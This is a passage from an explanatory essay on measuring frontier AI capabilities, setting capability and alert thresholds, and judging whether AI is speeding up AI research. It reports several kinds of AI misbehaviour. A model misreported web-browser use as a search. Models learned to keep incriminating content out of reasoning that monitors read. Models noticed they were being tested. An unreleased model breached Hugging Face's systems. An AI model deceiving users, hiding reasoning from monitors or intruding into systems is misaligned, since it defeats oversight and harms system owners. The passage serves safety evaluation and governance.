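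Anthropic concludes that models could handle more independence than people give them, and it calls the difference a "deployment overhang". That is probably right, but the two figures that suggest a large overhang can't show its size. METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and turn length measures how long the model works, so a model that does five hours of human work in 42 minutes would produce both figures. A faster model would also have shorter turns without being less able.

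Usage data can also indicate much greater ability than tests do. In its January report on the economic uses of Claude, Anthropic (2026) plotted success against the time a person would need for the same task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% success rate at two hours in METR's tests, about 3.5 hours in the API data, and about 19 hours on Claude.ai, the consumer chatbot. Users split large jobs into steps, correct the model along the way, and tend to bring work that they expect to succeed. The success ratings also came from Claude itself. METR's figure is the better one to use for the model's unaided ability on a fixed set of tasks, because the 19-hour figure reflects what people and the model achieve together on tasks the people chose.

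### When the mix of tasks changes

Because users pick the tasks, they can move a success rate without any change in the model. Take a model that succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones. Its overall rate is

$$\text{overall} = (\text{share easy} \times \text{success on easy}) + (\text{share hard} \times \text{success on hard})$$

If a model succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, and 80% of its tasks are easy, its overall success rate is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82%. As users come to trust the model, they bring it harder work, and the mix shifts to 60% easy and 40% hard. The overall rate falls to 74%, and an engineer who saw only that rate would start looking for a fault. Suppose the developer then releases a better model, which succeeds at 92% of easy tasks and 55% of hard ones.

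| Model | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Overall at 80/20 | Overall at 60/40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 90% | 50% | 82% | 74% |
| Better | 92% | 55% | 85% | 77% |

The overall success rate on the dashboard falls from 82% to 77% over the whole period, although the new model beats the old one on both kinds of task. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. The rate drops by about five points because the harder mix of tasks lowers it by eight and the better model raises it by three. To separate these effects, the developer can record success for each kind of task and recompute the overall rate at a fixed mix. At an 80/20 mix, the rate rises from 82% with the old model to 85% with the new one.

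The correction fails within a category if the tasks in it have become harder. The mix of users also affects the success rate. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, Anthropic's data for February 2026 show that people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded more often than newer users, even on the same type of task with the same model. An influx of new users would therefore lower the success rate.

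Something similar may have happened with Claude Code. Its longest turns became shorter after mid-January 2026, and its user base doubled between January and mid-February. Suppose that one turn in a thousand had exceeded 45 minutes, and that the new users took as many turns as the existing ones but none that long. Only one turn in two thousand would then exceed 45 minutes, and the 99.9th percentile would drop below that mark even if nobody had changed their habits. Anthropic suspects that the end of the holidays also contributed, as people returned from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. The dip continued into February, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, so a reader who treated turn length as a measure of ability would have seen a decline just as a newer model arrived.

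Comparing use shortly before and after a model's release leaves less time for the mix of tasks to change. METR is doing this with about 250,000 Claude Code conversations from April and May 2026, which span a Claude model's release. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that METR's early results suggest newer models save users considerably more time. But a release can itself change what people attempt, so even this comparison doesn't hold the tasks constant.

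### Running a new model on old tasks

A developer can compare two models on the same tasks. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) start with real conversations with an earlier model, after software has removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the unreleased model write the next response. An AI grader then counts the responses that show a given kind of misbehaviour, to forecast how common it will be after release. Once the model is released, they run the same grader on real traffic to check how accurate the forecast was.

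A team at OpenAI tested the simulation on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series and compared it with the company's usual test, a collection of difficult prompts. In the 13 comparable cases where the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 and the difficult prompts in 7.

The simulation was less successful at estimating exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as for the previous model. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

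That problem is worse for agents, which open files, run programs and send messages. Letting an untested model do this on live systems could cause the harm that the simulation is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another model simulate the tools, with access to the original transcript and a copy of the code as it stood at the time. They then asked a judge model to pick the real run from a pair, a task in which guessing would select the simulated run 50% of the time. The judge chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them.

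OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to 54,218 tasks that the company's staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each wrote a new final turn for every task. A monitor graded these turns from 0 to 4 for misaligned behaviour. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, 53% fewer than Sol's 73.

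There were so few flags that, from chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The judge mistook Astra's simulated run for the real one in 42.6% of pairs, so the simulation was slightly less convincing than before. In 9.6% of runs, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness that it might be in a test, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Excluding every task where either model showed this awareness gives a similar reduction of about 57%.

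The monitor's reliance on that written reasoning is a bigger worry. According to the same system card, Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it writes there. Some of the drop in flags could therefore be due to misbehaviour becoming harder to see. Even so, a drop this large on identical tasks is useful evidence that Astra is less prone to overstep than Sol, at least in work like that of OpenAI's staff.

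The simulation did not measure the limit of Astra's ability. OpenAI rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level, because with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. Rerunning old coding tasks was unlikely to show this, because employees had chosen the tasks with earlier models in mind, each model wrote only the last turn, and the tools were simulated. A developer could grade the same runs for success, which would remove the effect of changes in the mix of tasks. But if the older model already completed most of the tasks, the newer one would have little room to do better, as on a saturated benchmark.

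### What a success proves, and what its absence leaves open

Suppose a security firm's logs contain one case in which an agent found an unknown flaw in a program and wrote a working exploit. If the case is genuine, the deployed system has that ability in that setting, even if it failed a thousand times elsewhere. But one case does not show how often the system would succeed, how much the firm's own expert contributed, or whether the model could do the same without the firm's tools.

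Someone has to verify that an apparent success is real. If five of 500,000 sessions contain working exploits and a classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will produce about 5,000 false reports, and only about one flag in a thousand will be real. Logs can also record actions that never took place in the outside world. Anthropic found apparent data thefts among its API tool calls but believes many were evaluations, and it couldn't tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered went through. The surest check is to rerun the exploit on an isolated copy of the program.

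A log with no successes is much weaker evidence, because usually hardly anyone has tried. If a share *a* of *n* independent sessions attempts the task, and the model succeeds in a share *p* of those attempts, the chance of at least one success in the log is

$$1-(1-ap)^n$$

If one session in a million attempts the exploit and the model succeeds half the time, the chance of recording at least one success in a million sessions is only 39%. The developer would therefore be more likely than not to see no successes, even though the model is capable of the task. If the model refuses every such request, the attempt rate *a* is effectively zero, and the log will show no successes however capable the model is.

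Recorded failures can put an upper limit on a model's success rate. If 300 independent attempts all fail, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1% for those users, prompts and tools. But ordinary users rarely try as hard as a careful tester or a well-funded attacker would, so the model may be capable of much more than the data show. Logs also leave out anything users didn't think to ask.

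Deployment simulation also tends to miss rare events. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it is a little under 10%.

A developer who finds one verified exploit in the logs has good reason to run the next full evaluation early, but going three months without finding any is not a reason to postpone it.

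## Capability thresholds and what they are meant to mark

Capability thresholds are the levels of ability at which a frontier developer will strengthen safeguards or take other action. Developers try to write them down before they have evidence that a model can do something dangerous, such as a verified exploit in its logs, because they would still have to decide how much of that ability is too much.

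### Compute, outcomes, risk and capability

Lawmakers and companies can also set thresholds on other quantities. The simplest is training compute, for which the EU uses a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A developer knows how much compute it will use before training starts, and there is no need to agree on how to test for it. But the same amount of compute keeps producing more capable models as algorithms improve. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a figure used for illustration in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Developers could then match today's 10<sup>25</sup> model with 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations next year and 3.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> in three years, far below the threshold.

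An outcome threshold triggers action once a specified event has occurred. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Everyone would know when such a threshold had been crossed, but safeguards introduced then would come too late to prevent the harm.

A threshold on estimated risk limits the chance of such harm, with the safeguards taken into account. This is closest to what people care about, and the hardest to calculate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people a year seriously try to build a biological weapon. A model without safeguards would raise each one's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.1%, and the safeguards stop 90% of them from getting its help. The expected number of extra successes is

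$$200 \times 0.0009 \times 0.1 = 0.018 \text{ a year}$$

or about one every 56 years. If the number of attackers, the added chance of success and the share who get past the safeguards could each be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the answer could be anything from one every two years to one every 1,500.

A capability threshold avoids most of this guesswork because it concerns only what the model can do, but for the same reason it is a poor measure of danger. A model kept inside a laboratory and an identical one open to the public fall on the same side of the threshold, though terrorists can get access only to the public one. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) combines the two approaches. A model's capabilities determine whether it needs extra safeguards, and an estimate of the risk remaining after those safeguards determines whether Google may release it.

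### What three companies have written down

OpenAI has two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it could open a new route with no ready precedent. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model and while it is developing a Critical one. It rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026.

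Google sets its Critical Capability Levels by identifying the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and working out the minimum abilities it would need to do so. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels, which mark risks that are significant but less than severe and call for proportionately lighter measures. So far it has one for weapons of mass destruction and one for models that might escape human control.

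Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, has a table of four thresholds. For each one, the company lists what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Area | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High: meaningfully helps novices create known threats. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle without people | Critical: helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Tracked: the same for significant harm; both also cover nuclear and radiological weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could be catastrophic. Separately: replaces the scarce experts needed for new weapons |
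| Cyber attacks | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws. Critical: does this for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | No threshold of its own |
| AI research | High: worth as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automated AI research | Acceleration: has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. Automation: can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Can replace all of the company's research staff at competitive cost, or doubles the rate of progress |
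| Loss of control | Under study, with no threshold | Tracked: stealthy and aware enough of its situation that Google cannot rule out its undermining human control | Has enough access, trust and independence that disastrous sabotage is plausible |

Google also has an exploratory level for models that can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour.

Many of these definitions compare the model with a fixed point in the past. For biological weapons, OpenAI compares the help a model gives with the help available from the tools of 2021. Google's baseline is a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's baseline for new weapons is a world with only the best models of 2023. If a developer compared each new model only with its predecessor, small improvements could add up to a dangerous increase without any of them looking large.

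OpenAI's definitions date from April 2025 and may soon change. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting them because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023.

### Why Anthropic gave up fixed safety levels

Until February 2026, Anthropic tied its thresholds to AI Safety Levels, which were set standards for security and safety measures. A model that reached a threshold had to meet the matching standard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) repeated the company's 2023 public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless such measures kept the risk acceptable.

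The standards proved hard to write in advance. In its first policy, for example, Anthropic treated a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 it downgraded this to a checkpoint that would prompt more testing, because it had concluded that the ability did not require those safeguards at the level first considered. In the same revision it stopped naming its tests in advance, because fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Anthropic now uses safety levels only to describe protections it already has, and calls fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid".

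Anthropic also cites competition. It argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development and the cautious one would lose influence. The company therefore no longer promises to follow its own recommendations for the industry if its rivals do not. This weakens its commitment more than dropping the checklists did. A threshold can be binding even if it is flexible about which safeguards count, but a developer whose response depends on its competitors can cross the threshold without pausing.

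Anthropic asks for a strong argument that a model will not cause a catastrophe, in place of the fixed standards. It publishes its reasoning in Risk Reports every three to six months. An argument can include evidence that no checklist anticipated, but Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good one.

Anthropic's own risk reports have already produced such disagreements. METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. When METR reviewed the next report, from August, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A checklist would have caused fewer disputes, mainly because it is easier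 to check than a judgment about risk.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. The company wants to work towards safety cases, the structured arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use, but admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation.

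### Thresholds on the speed of progress

All three companies have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because such a model could soon lead to others that cross every other threshold in the table. Anthropic's threshold has two conditions. First, the company observes or expects overall AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would otherwise expect, and also at double the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research. Second, automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

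By "double the rate", Anthropic means two years of ordinary progress in one. Its example starts with training compute that grows threefold in a year while algorithms become three times as efficient, so that the "effective scale-up" is 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years multiply to

$$9 \times 9 = 81$$

so the doubled rate is 81-fold a year. Doubling the 9 to get 18 would be a mistake, because it would add only about a third of a year's progress. If compute still grows only threefold, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three years of their usual improvement in one.

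OpenAI's Critical level requires much more. One of its tests requires an improvement as large as that from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 in about four weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. On Anthropic's example figures, progress five times as fast would mean a scale-up of 9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59,000-fold, a year. Google requires progress to be "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and gives no number. The same acceleration could therefore put a model past Google's and Anthropic's thresholds but well short of OpenAI's.

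Applying Anthropic's test requires comparing two slopes on an index of general capability. Suppose the index used to rise by 12 points a year, or 15 in its fastest stretch, and now rises by 26. Progress is then 2.2 times the usual rate but only 1.7 times the fastest one, so the test is not yet satisfied. The location of the index's zero does not matter, but a point has to represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale, which is hard to guarantee, as the earlier discussion of time horizons showed.

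Slopes also take time to measure. A developer might finish a model every three months, with a random error of about three points in each score. If the true rate has just doubled from 12 to 24 points a year, the first three models will put the ratio of the new rate to the old between about 0.6 and 3.4, with 95% confidence. With five models, after a year, the range narrows to between 1.4 and 2.6.

A public dashboard can also miss the newest models, which may be secret. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still claim that progress had continued at its old pace apart from one jump. Including the company's recent internal models rules out that claim and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

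The higher figure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for the assessment. Using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, they found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, so the result is consistent with the doubling that Anthropic's test requires but does not establish it.

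The choice of method affects the estimate about as much as chance does. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses and fell to 1.4 when METR included every developer's models. One possible explanation is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models. METR judges overall that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, though it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. This is the best outside estimate available, but it is too imprecise to distinguish a ratio of 1.9 from one of 2.1.

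### Is AI causing the speed-up?

Even a perfectly measured doubling in the pace of progress would not show that AI caused it, because a company can also progress faster by hiring more researchers, buying more chips or having a good idea. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration that began in late 2025. It thinks other factors probably contributed at the start, but attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI.

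If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the speed-up is 0.9, of which AI accounts for 0.72. Without AI, Anthropic would be moving at 1.18 times its old pace. If AI accounted for only half of the speed-up, the figure would be 1.45. Outsiders cannot check which is closer, because Anthropic had METR redact most of the evidence it found most informative, to avoid giving other developers a guide to going faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but added that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

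Some of the public evidence comes from employees' own estimates. Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. But the figures come from interviews and informal Slack polls. In May, METR had dismissed an earlier Anthropic survey as weak evidence, partly because people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

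The amount of code written is also a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. If a researcher spends half the week writing code and AI makes that part ten times as fast, the week's work takes 55% as long, which is a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Even if writing code took no time, output would at most double. More code may also lead to few extra discoveries. In a discussion of an estimate by Kwa, one participant said they could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often.

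Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, treats capability as the product of training compute and better algorithms. If compute growth has not sped up, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. To find better algorithms, researchers need both labour and computing power for experiments. In the simple model Cotra uses, the two matter equally:

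$$\text{speed of algorithmic progress} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experiment compute}}$$

With the same computing power, a speed-up of two to three times requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easy ideas run out faster when research speeds up. The result is close to the staff's own estimate of 12, but the match depends on how the formula weights labour and compute. If labour counted for 70% and compute for 30%, tripling the speed would take only 4.8 times the labour. The calculation also assumes that AI caused the doubling, so it cannot be used as evidence that AI did.

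A more convincing test would take AI away from half of the research teams for a few months and compare the two groups' results, but a company competing with rivals has little reason to run it. Anthropic's rule requires only that a substantial contribution from AI be "plausible", and METR's findings comfortably meet that standard. Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold.

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion on different grounds. In a filing for its stock market listing on November 10, 2026, it stated that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because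 one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. The words "observe or expect" let Anthropic act before the trend is certain, but they also let it rely on a forecast that outsiders cannot test.

Google may also use evidence of how much it has sped up its own AI research to judge how close it is to its thresholds in that area. It reasons that no outside group is likely to put significantly more effort into such research than it does.

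But a company's progress can look steady even when AI contributes a great deal. If progress from other sources slowed by half and AI doubled the resulting rate, a capability index would still rise in a straight line. Anthropic considered this case when it revised its policy in July, and decided that it would not count as crossing the threshold, because a steady trend gives no strong reason to expect runaway progress. That is sensible for a threshold meant to detect the start of runaway progress, but a steady index, at Google or anywhere else, is still poor evidence that AI contributes little to research.

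### The argument for capability thresholds

The case for these thresholds depends on three premises:

1. A model gains a dangerous ability before anyone, including the model, does serious harm with it.
2. Testers can measure that ability.
3. A developer can decide beforehand how much of it calls for action.

If all three hold, there is time between the ability and the harm in which to build safeguards.

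Developers sometimes discover what a model can do only through the harm it causes. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during evaluations. Checking a threshold only before release would have been too late in these cases. Developers can respond by testing earlier and setting lower thresholds, as Google did with its tracked level for stealthy models. These changes don't help with harms that require little skill, such as large numbers of crude scams, where the number of users matters more than the model's ability.

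The weaker premise is that dangerous capabilities can be measured. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it can find tests that reflect the potential for harm. Yet the definitions rely on words such as "meaningful" and "significantly", and critics object that hardly any result could prove some of these definitions wrong. OpenAI's High level for self-improvement, for example, compares a model's help to that of a strong mid-career engineer. Suppose OpenAI's researchers finish projects 40% faster with a new model. One manager thinks such an engineer would help about that much, and another thinks the engineer would help twice as much. They could not settle the matter from the published definition. OpenAI's speed test for the Critical level is much more precise, since a developer can measure whether an improvement took a fifth of the time. But OpenAI labels it a lagging indicator, and the speed-up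 must last for several months before it counts.

The same vagueness is common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published by Stelling, Murray and colleagues in December 2025, scored twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria included quantitative risk indicators, which are measurements with a stated limit that would show when a risk had become too high. The companies scored between 8% and 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. The standard is demanding, since aviation and nuclear power have decades of accident data to draw on, and all three companies have since revised their rules or begun to. Even so, the scores support the complaint that outsiders often cannot tell from a published framework whether a model has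 crossed a threshold.

More numbers would help, but a number can go out of date faster than a description. If a company defined its biological threshold as a score of 75% on a particular test, a harmless model could exceed it because the questions had leaked, and a dangerous model could score below it because it was badly prompted. It seems better to describe the dangerous ability in words and attach numerical warning levels that the developer can update as tests improve. Anthropic leaves room for this in its policy by suggesting that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds might be sensible additions for automated research.

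Thresholds also assume that a developer can fix the line beforehand, which has worked badly in practice. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research, which it admits "has proven difficult to operationalize", in April and July 2026, and its threshold for new weapons in May. The thezvi post *Anthropic Risk Report* predicts that a lab whose model technically crosses a line in a way that seems harmless will change the line or find some other way to ignore it. It argues that labs should honour thresholds even then, because a commitment is worth little if its maker decides case by case whether it counts.

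Anthropic's behaviour in November is some evidence against the most pessimistic version of this view. The July revision had narrowed the threshold, and the company could have cited its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 and waited, but it declared the threshold met. This is only one case, and a company about to sell shares has its own reasons to disclose such a judgement early. Anthropic also publishes a log of its changes, so outsiders can compare the old and new wording and ask whether a model would have met the earlier threshold.

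## Early warning: alert thresholds and safety buffers

An alert threshold is set below a capability threshold so that a developer has time to prepare safeguards before a model reaches the higher level. The distance between the two levels is the safety buffer. If the buffer is too small, the alert comes too late to help, but if it is too large, alerts go off long before there is any danger and people learn to ignore them.

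### Why the warning has to come first

Suppose a developer's experts believe that a model with a 50% time horizon of 160 hours (an invented figure, equal to about a month of full-time work for a person) would be dangerous without stronger safeguards. The developer tests its best model every six months and has no alert threshold, so it does nothing when the latest reading is 159 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the pace METR estimated in November 2026, the best model at the next test will have a horizon of about 500 hours. Preparing the safeguards takes two more months, and by then the horizon is about 740 hours. The developer has therefore had a model above the 160-hour limit for almost eight months without the stronger safeguards.

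An alert threshold has to leave enough margin to cover the longest possible wait for the next test plus the time needed to respond. It also has to allow for a model being more capable than its test result indicates, either because the test was imprecise or because someone later finds a better way to use the model.

### Calculating the buffer

Time horizons grow by multiplication, so the buffer is a ratio:

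$$\text{buffer} = 2^{(T+R)/d} \times m \times e \qquad\qquad \text{alert threshold} = \frac{\text{capability threshold}}{\text{buffer}}$$

Here *T* is the number of months between tests, *R* is the number of months needed to respond, and *d* is the doubling time in months. The factor *m* allows for measurement error, and *e* allows for ability that better elicitation will bring out later.

With tests every six months and two months to respond, the alert has to allow for eight months of growth. That is 2.2 doublings, which multiply the horizon by 4.7. Without further allowances, the alert belongs at 160/4.7, or about 34 hours. If the true horizon could be 1.2 times the measured one, and better elicitation could add another 25%, the alert should be lower by a factor of 1.5, at about 23 hours.

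| Doubling time | Months between tests | Months to respond | Growth to cover | Alert without allowances | Alert with a 1.5-fold allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 6 | 2 | 4.7-fold | 34 hours | 23 hours |
| 3.6 months | 3 | 2 | 2.6-fold | 61 hours | 41 hours |
| 3.6 months | 6 | 6 | 10.1-fold | 16 hours | 11 hours |
| 7 months | 6 | 2 | 2.2-fold | 72 hours | 48 hours |

METR's highest time-horizon reading for a public model is 27 hours, which is below the 34-hour alert threshold but above the 23-hour threshold that includes the allowance. With the allowance, a developer with such a model should already be responding. It has to treat the model's horizon as about 40 hours, which at the current pace would grow to 160 hours in about seven months. If the developer waited six months for the next test, it would have one month left to do two months' work.

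Testing every three months raises the alert threshold from 23 hours to 41. Shortening the response by a month has the same effect as shortening the testing interval by a month. A developer could also stop improving the model as soon as the alert fires, so that its capabilities don't grow during the response. The threshold could then be 50 hours instead of 34, before allowances.

The same reasoning applies to Epoch AI's index, except that progress adds points. At 14 points a year, eight months of growth is about nine points, which the developer would subtract from the capability threshold.

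For a deployed model with frozen weights, the growth term is zero, leaving only the allowances. The formula is mainly for a series of models, though, because a developer's next model usually matters more than its last one.

### How large an allowance?

A 1.5-fold allowance is small compared with the uncertainty in current measurements. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the upper confidence limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate on the old task set and 2.3 times the estimate on the enlarged one. A 2.3-fold allowance for measurement error alone would put the alert at about 15 hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, Lee gives an estimate of 12 hours with an upper limit of 66 hours, which is 5.5 times the estimate. A 5.5-fold allowance would put the alert at about six hours.

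The choice of allowance affects when the alert fires. With the largest of these allowances, Claude Opus 4.6 would have set it off in February 2026. With the 2.3-fold allowance, it would have fired by May, when the best reading reached 16 hours, according to Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. With the 1.5-fold allowance, it would have fired in November, on the 27-hour reading. METR took that reading on newer and harder tasks, so the comparison is rough, but the same capability threshold could plausibly have produced an alert at any time over nine months.

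An alert threshold must also be at a level the test can measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less. In May, METR was still marking readings above 16 hours as unreliable, so a developer relying on its tests could not have dependably detected a model crossing 23 or 34 hours. Developers could avoid this problem by setting both levels in terms of the 80% horizon. Marcus points out that METR's tasks still had plenty of headroom at an 80% success rate.

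### How fixed buffers have fared

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to look for warning signs before a model needed stricter safeguards. It set a sixfold "scaling buffer", meaning that the tests were supposed to be easy enough that a model which failed them could be scaled up sixfold, counting both more computing power and better algorithms, without becoming dangerous. Anthropic was to repeat the tests every three months. It also built some of the elicitation allowance into the threshold itself, by counting a model as dangerous if further work costing less than 1% of its training budget would make it so.

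The time a sixfold buffer provides depends on the pace of progress. If effective scale grows ninefold a year, as in the example in Anthropic's current policy, sixfold growth takes about ten months. At double that pace it takes about five months, less than a six-month testing interval.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in a note on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests had finished three days late, and some tests had left out basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, Anthropic's methods could not give "confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on observation and rough forecasts instead of designing the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged the risk minimal while abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need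 quantitative predictions later.

The new policy lengthened the interval between tests to six months so that staff would not have to rush elicitation. This was sensible at the time. With a doubling time of seven months, the three extra months require a buffer about 1.35 times as large. If the extra time improves the tests enough to cut the measurement allowance from 2.3 to 1.5, the smaller allowance more than offsets this increase. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same three months require a buffer 1.78 times as large, and the smaller allowance no longer offsets the increase.

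Other early schemes used similar numbers. Google DeepMind (2024) aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning, with a buffer to cover the gap between rounds of testing. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies behind the frontier, proposes full testing after a fourfold increase or six months, whichever comes first. At the old pace of ninefold growth a year, a fourfold increase takes between seven and eight months, so the six-month limit would usually have come first. At the doubled pace it takes less than four months, so the compute limit would trigger testing instead.

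By February 2026, Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming more difficult and more subjective than it would like. It therefore published the kind of risk report that crossing the threshold would have required. Applying a safeguard early is reasonable when nobody can measure the buffer between a model and the threshold, at least when the safeguard is a document. This approach would be harder to sustain if the safeguard were a pause in training.

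Anthropic now does some of its reporting in response to events, as well as on a regular schedule. If it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

### Google's alert thresholds and checks for change

Google has also moved away from fixed multiples of compute. It carries out a full assessment of dangerous capabilities before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. The assessment consists mainly of "early warning evaluations", which test the model on specific threat scenarios with suitable tools and extra computing power. For each Critical Capability Level, Google sets an alert threshold designed to fire if a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. The threshold can draw on test scores, expert judgement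 and other information, so it need not be a single number.

Google keeps improving a model after this assessment. At the end of each post-training run, it typically checks whether the new version has changed enough to need another full assessment. The check covers the version's origins, size, the kinds of input it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. Google may also run quick versions of the early warning evaluations. It repeats the full assessment if the version has meaningful new capabilities or is materially better, and if Google believes this could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

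Testing a model whenever it changes is better than testing on a fixed schedule, because a single training run can add more ability than the model would gain in months without one. However, general benchmarks are a weak screen, since a version trained heavily on writing exploits might score barely higher on them. The quick threat-specific tests that would catch such a version are optional. Google can also skip the full assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers.

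When progress speeds up, Google may test more often or adjust the alert threshold. In the worked example, if the doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6, the developer could lower the alert threshold from 48 hours to 23, or keep it at 48 and test about every two months.

Gemini 3.1 Pro reached Google's alert threshold for cyber attacks but not the critical level, and Google kept its safeguards active. This is according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a website that archives technology companies' documents.

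*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, explains that alert thresholds, unlike Google's Tracked Capability Levels, only indicate that a model may be getting close to a critical level.

### Can a developer simply raise the alert?

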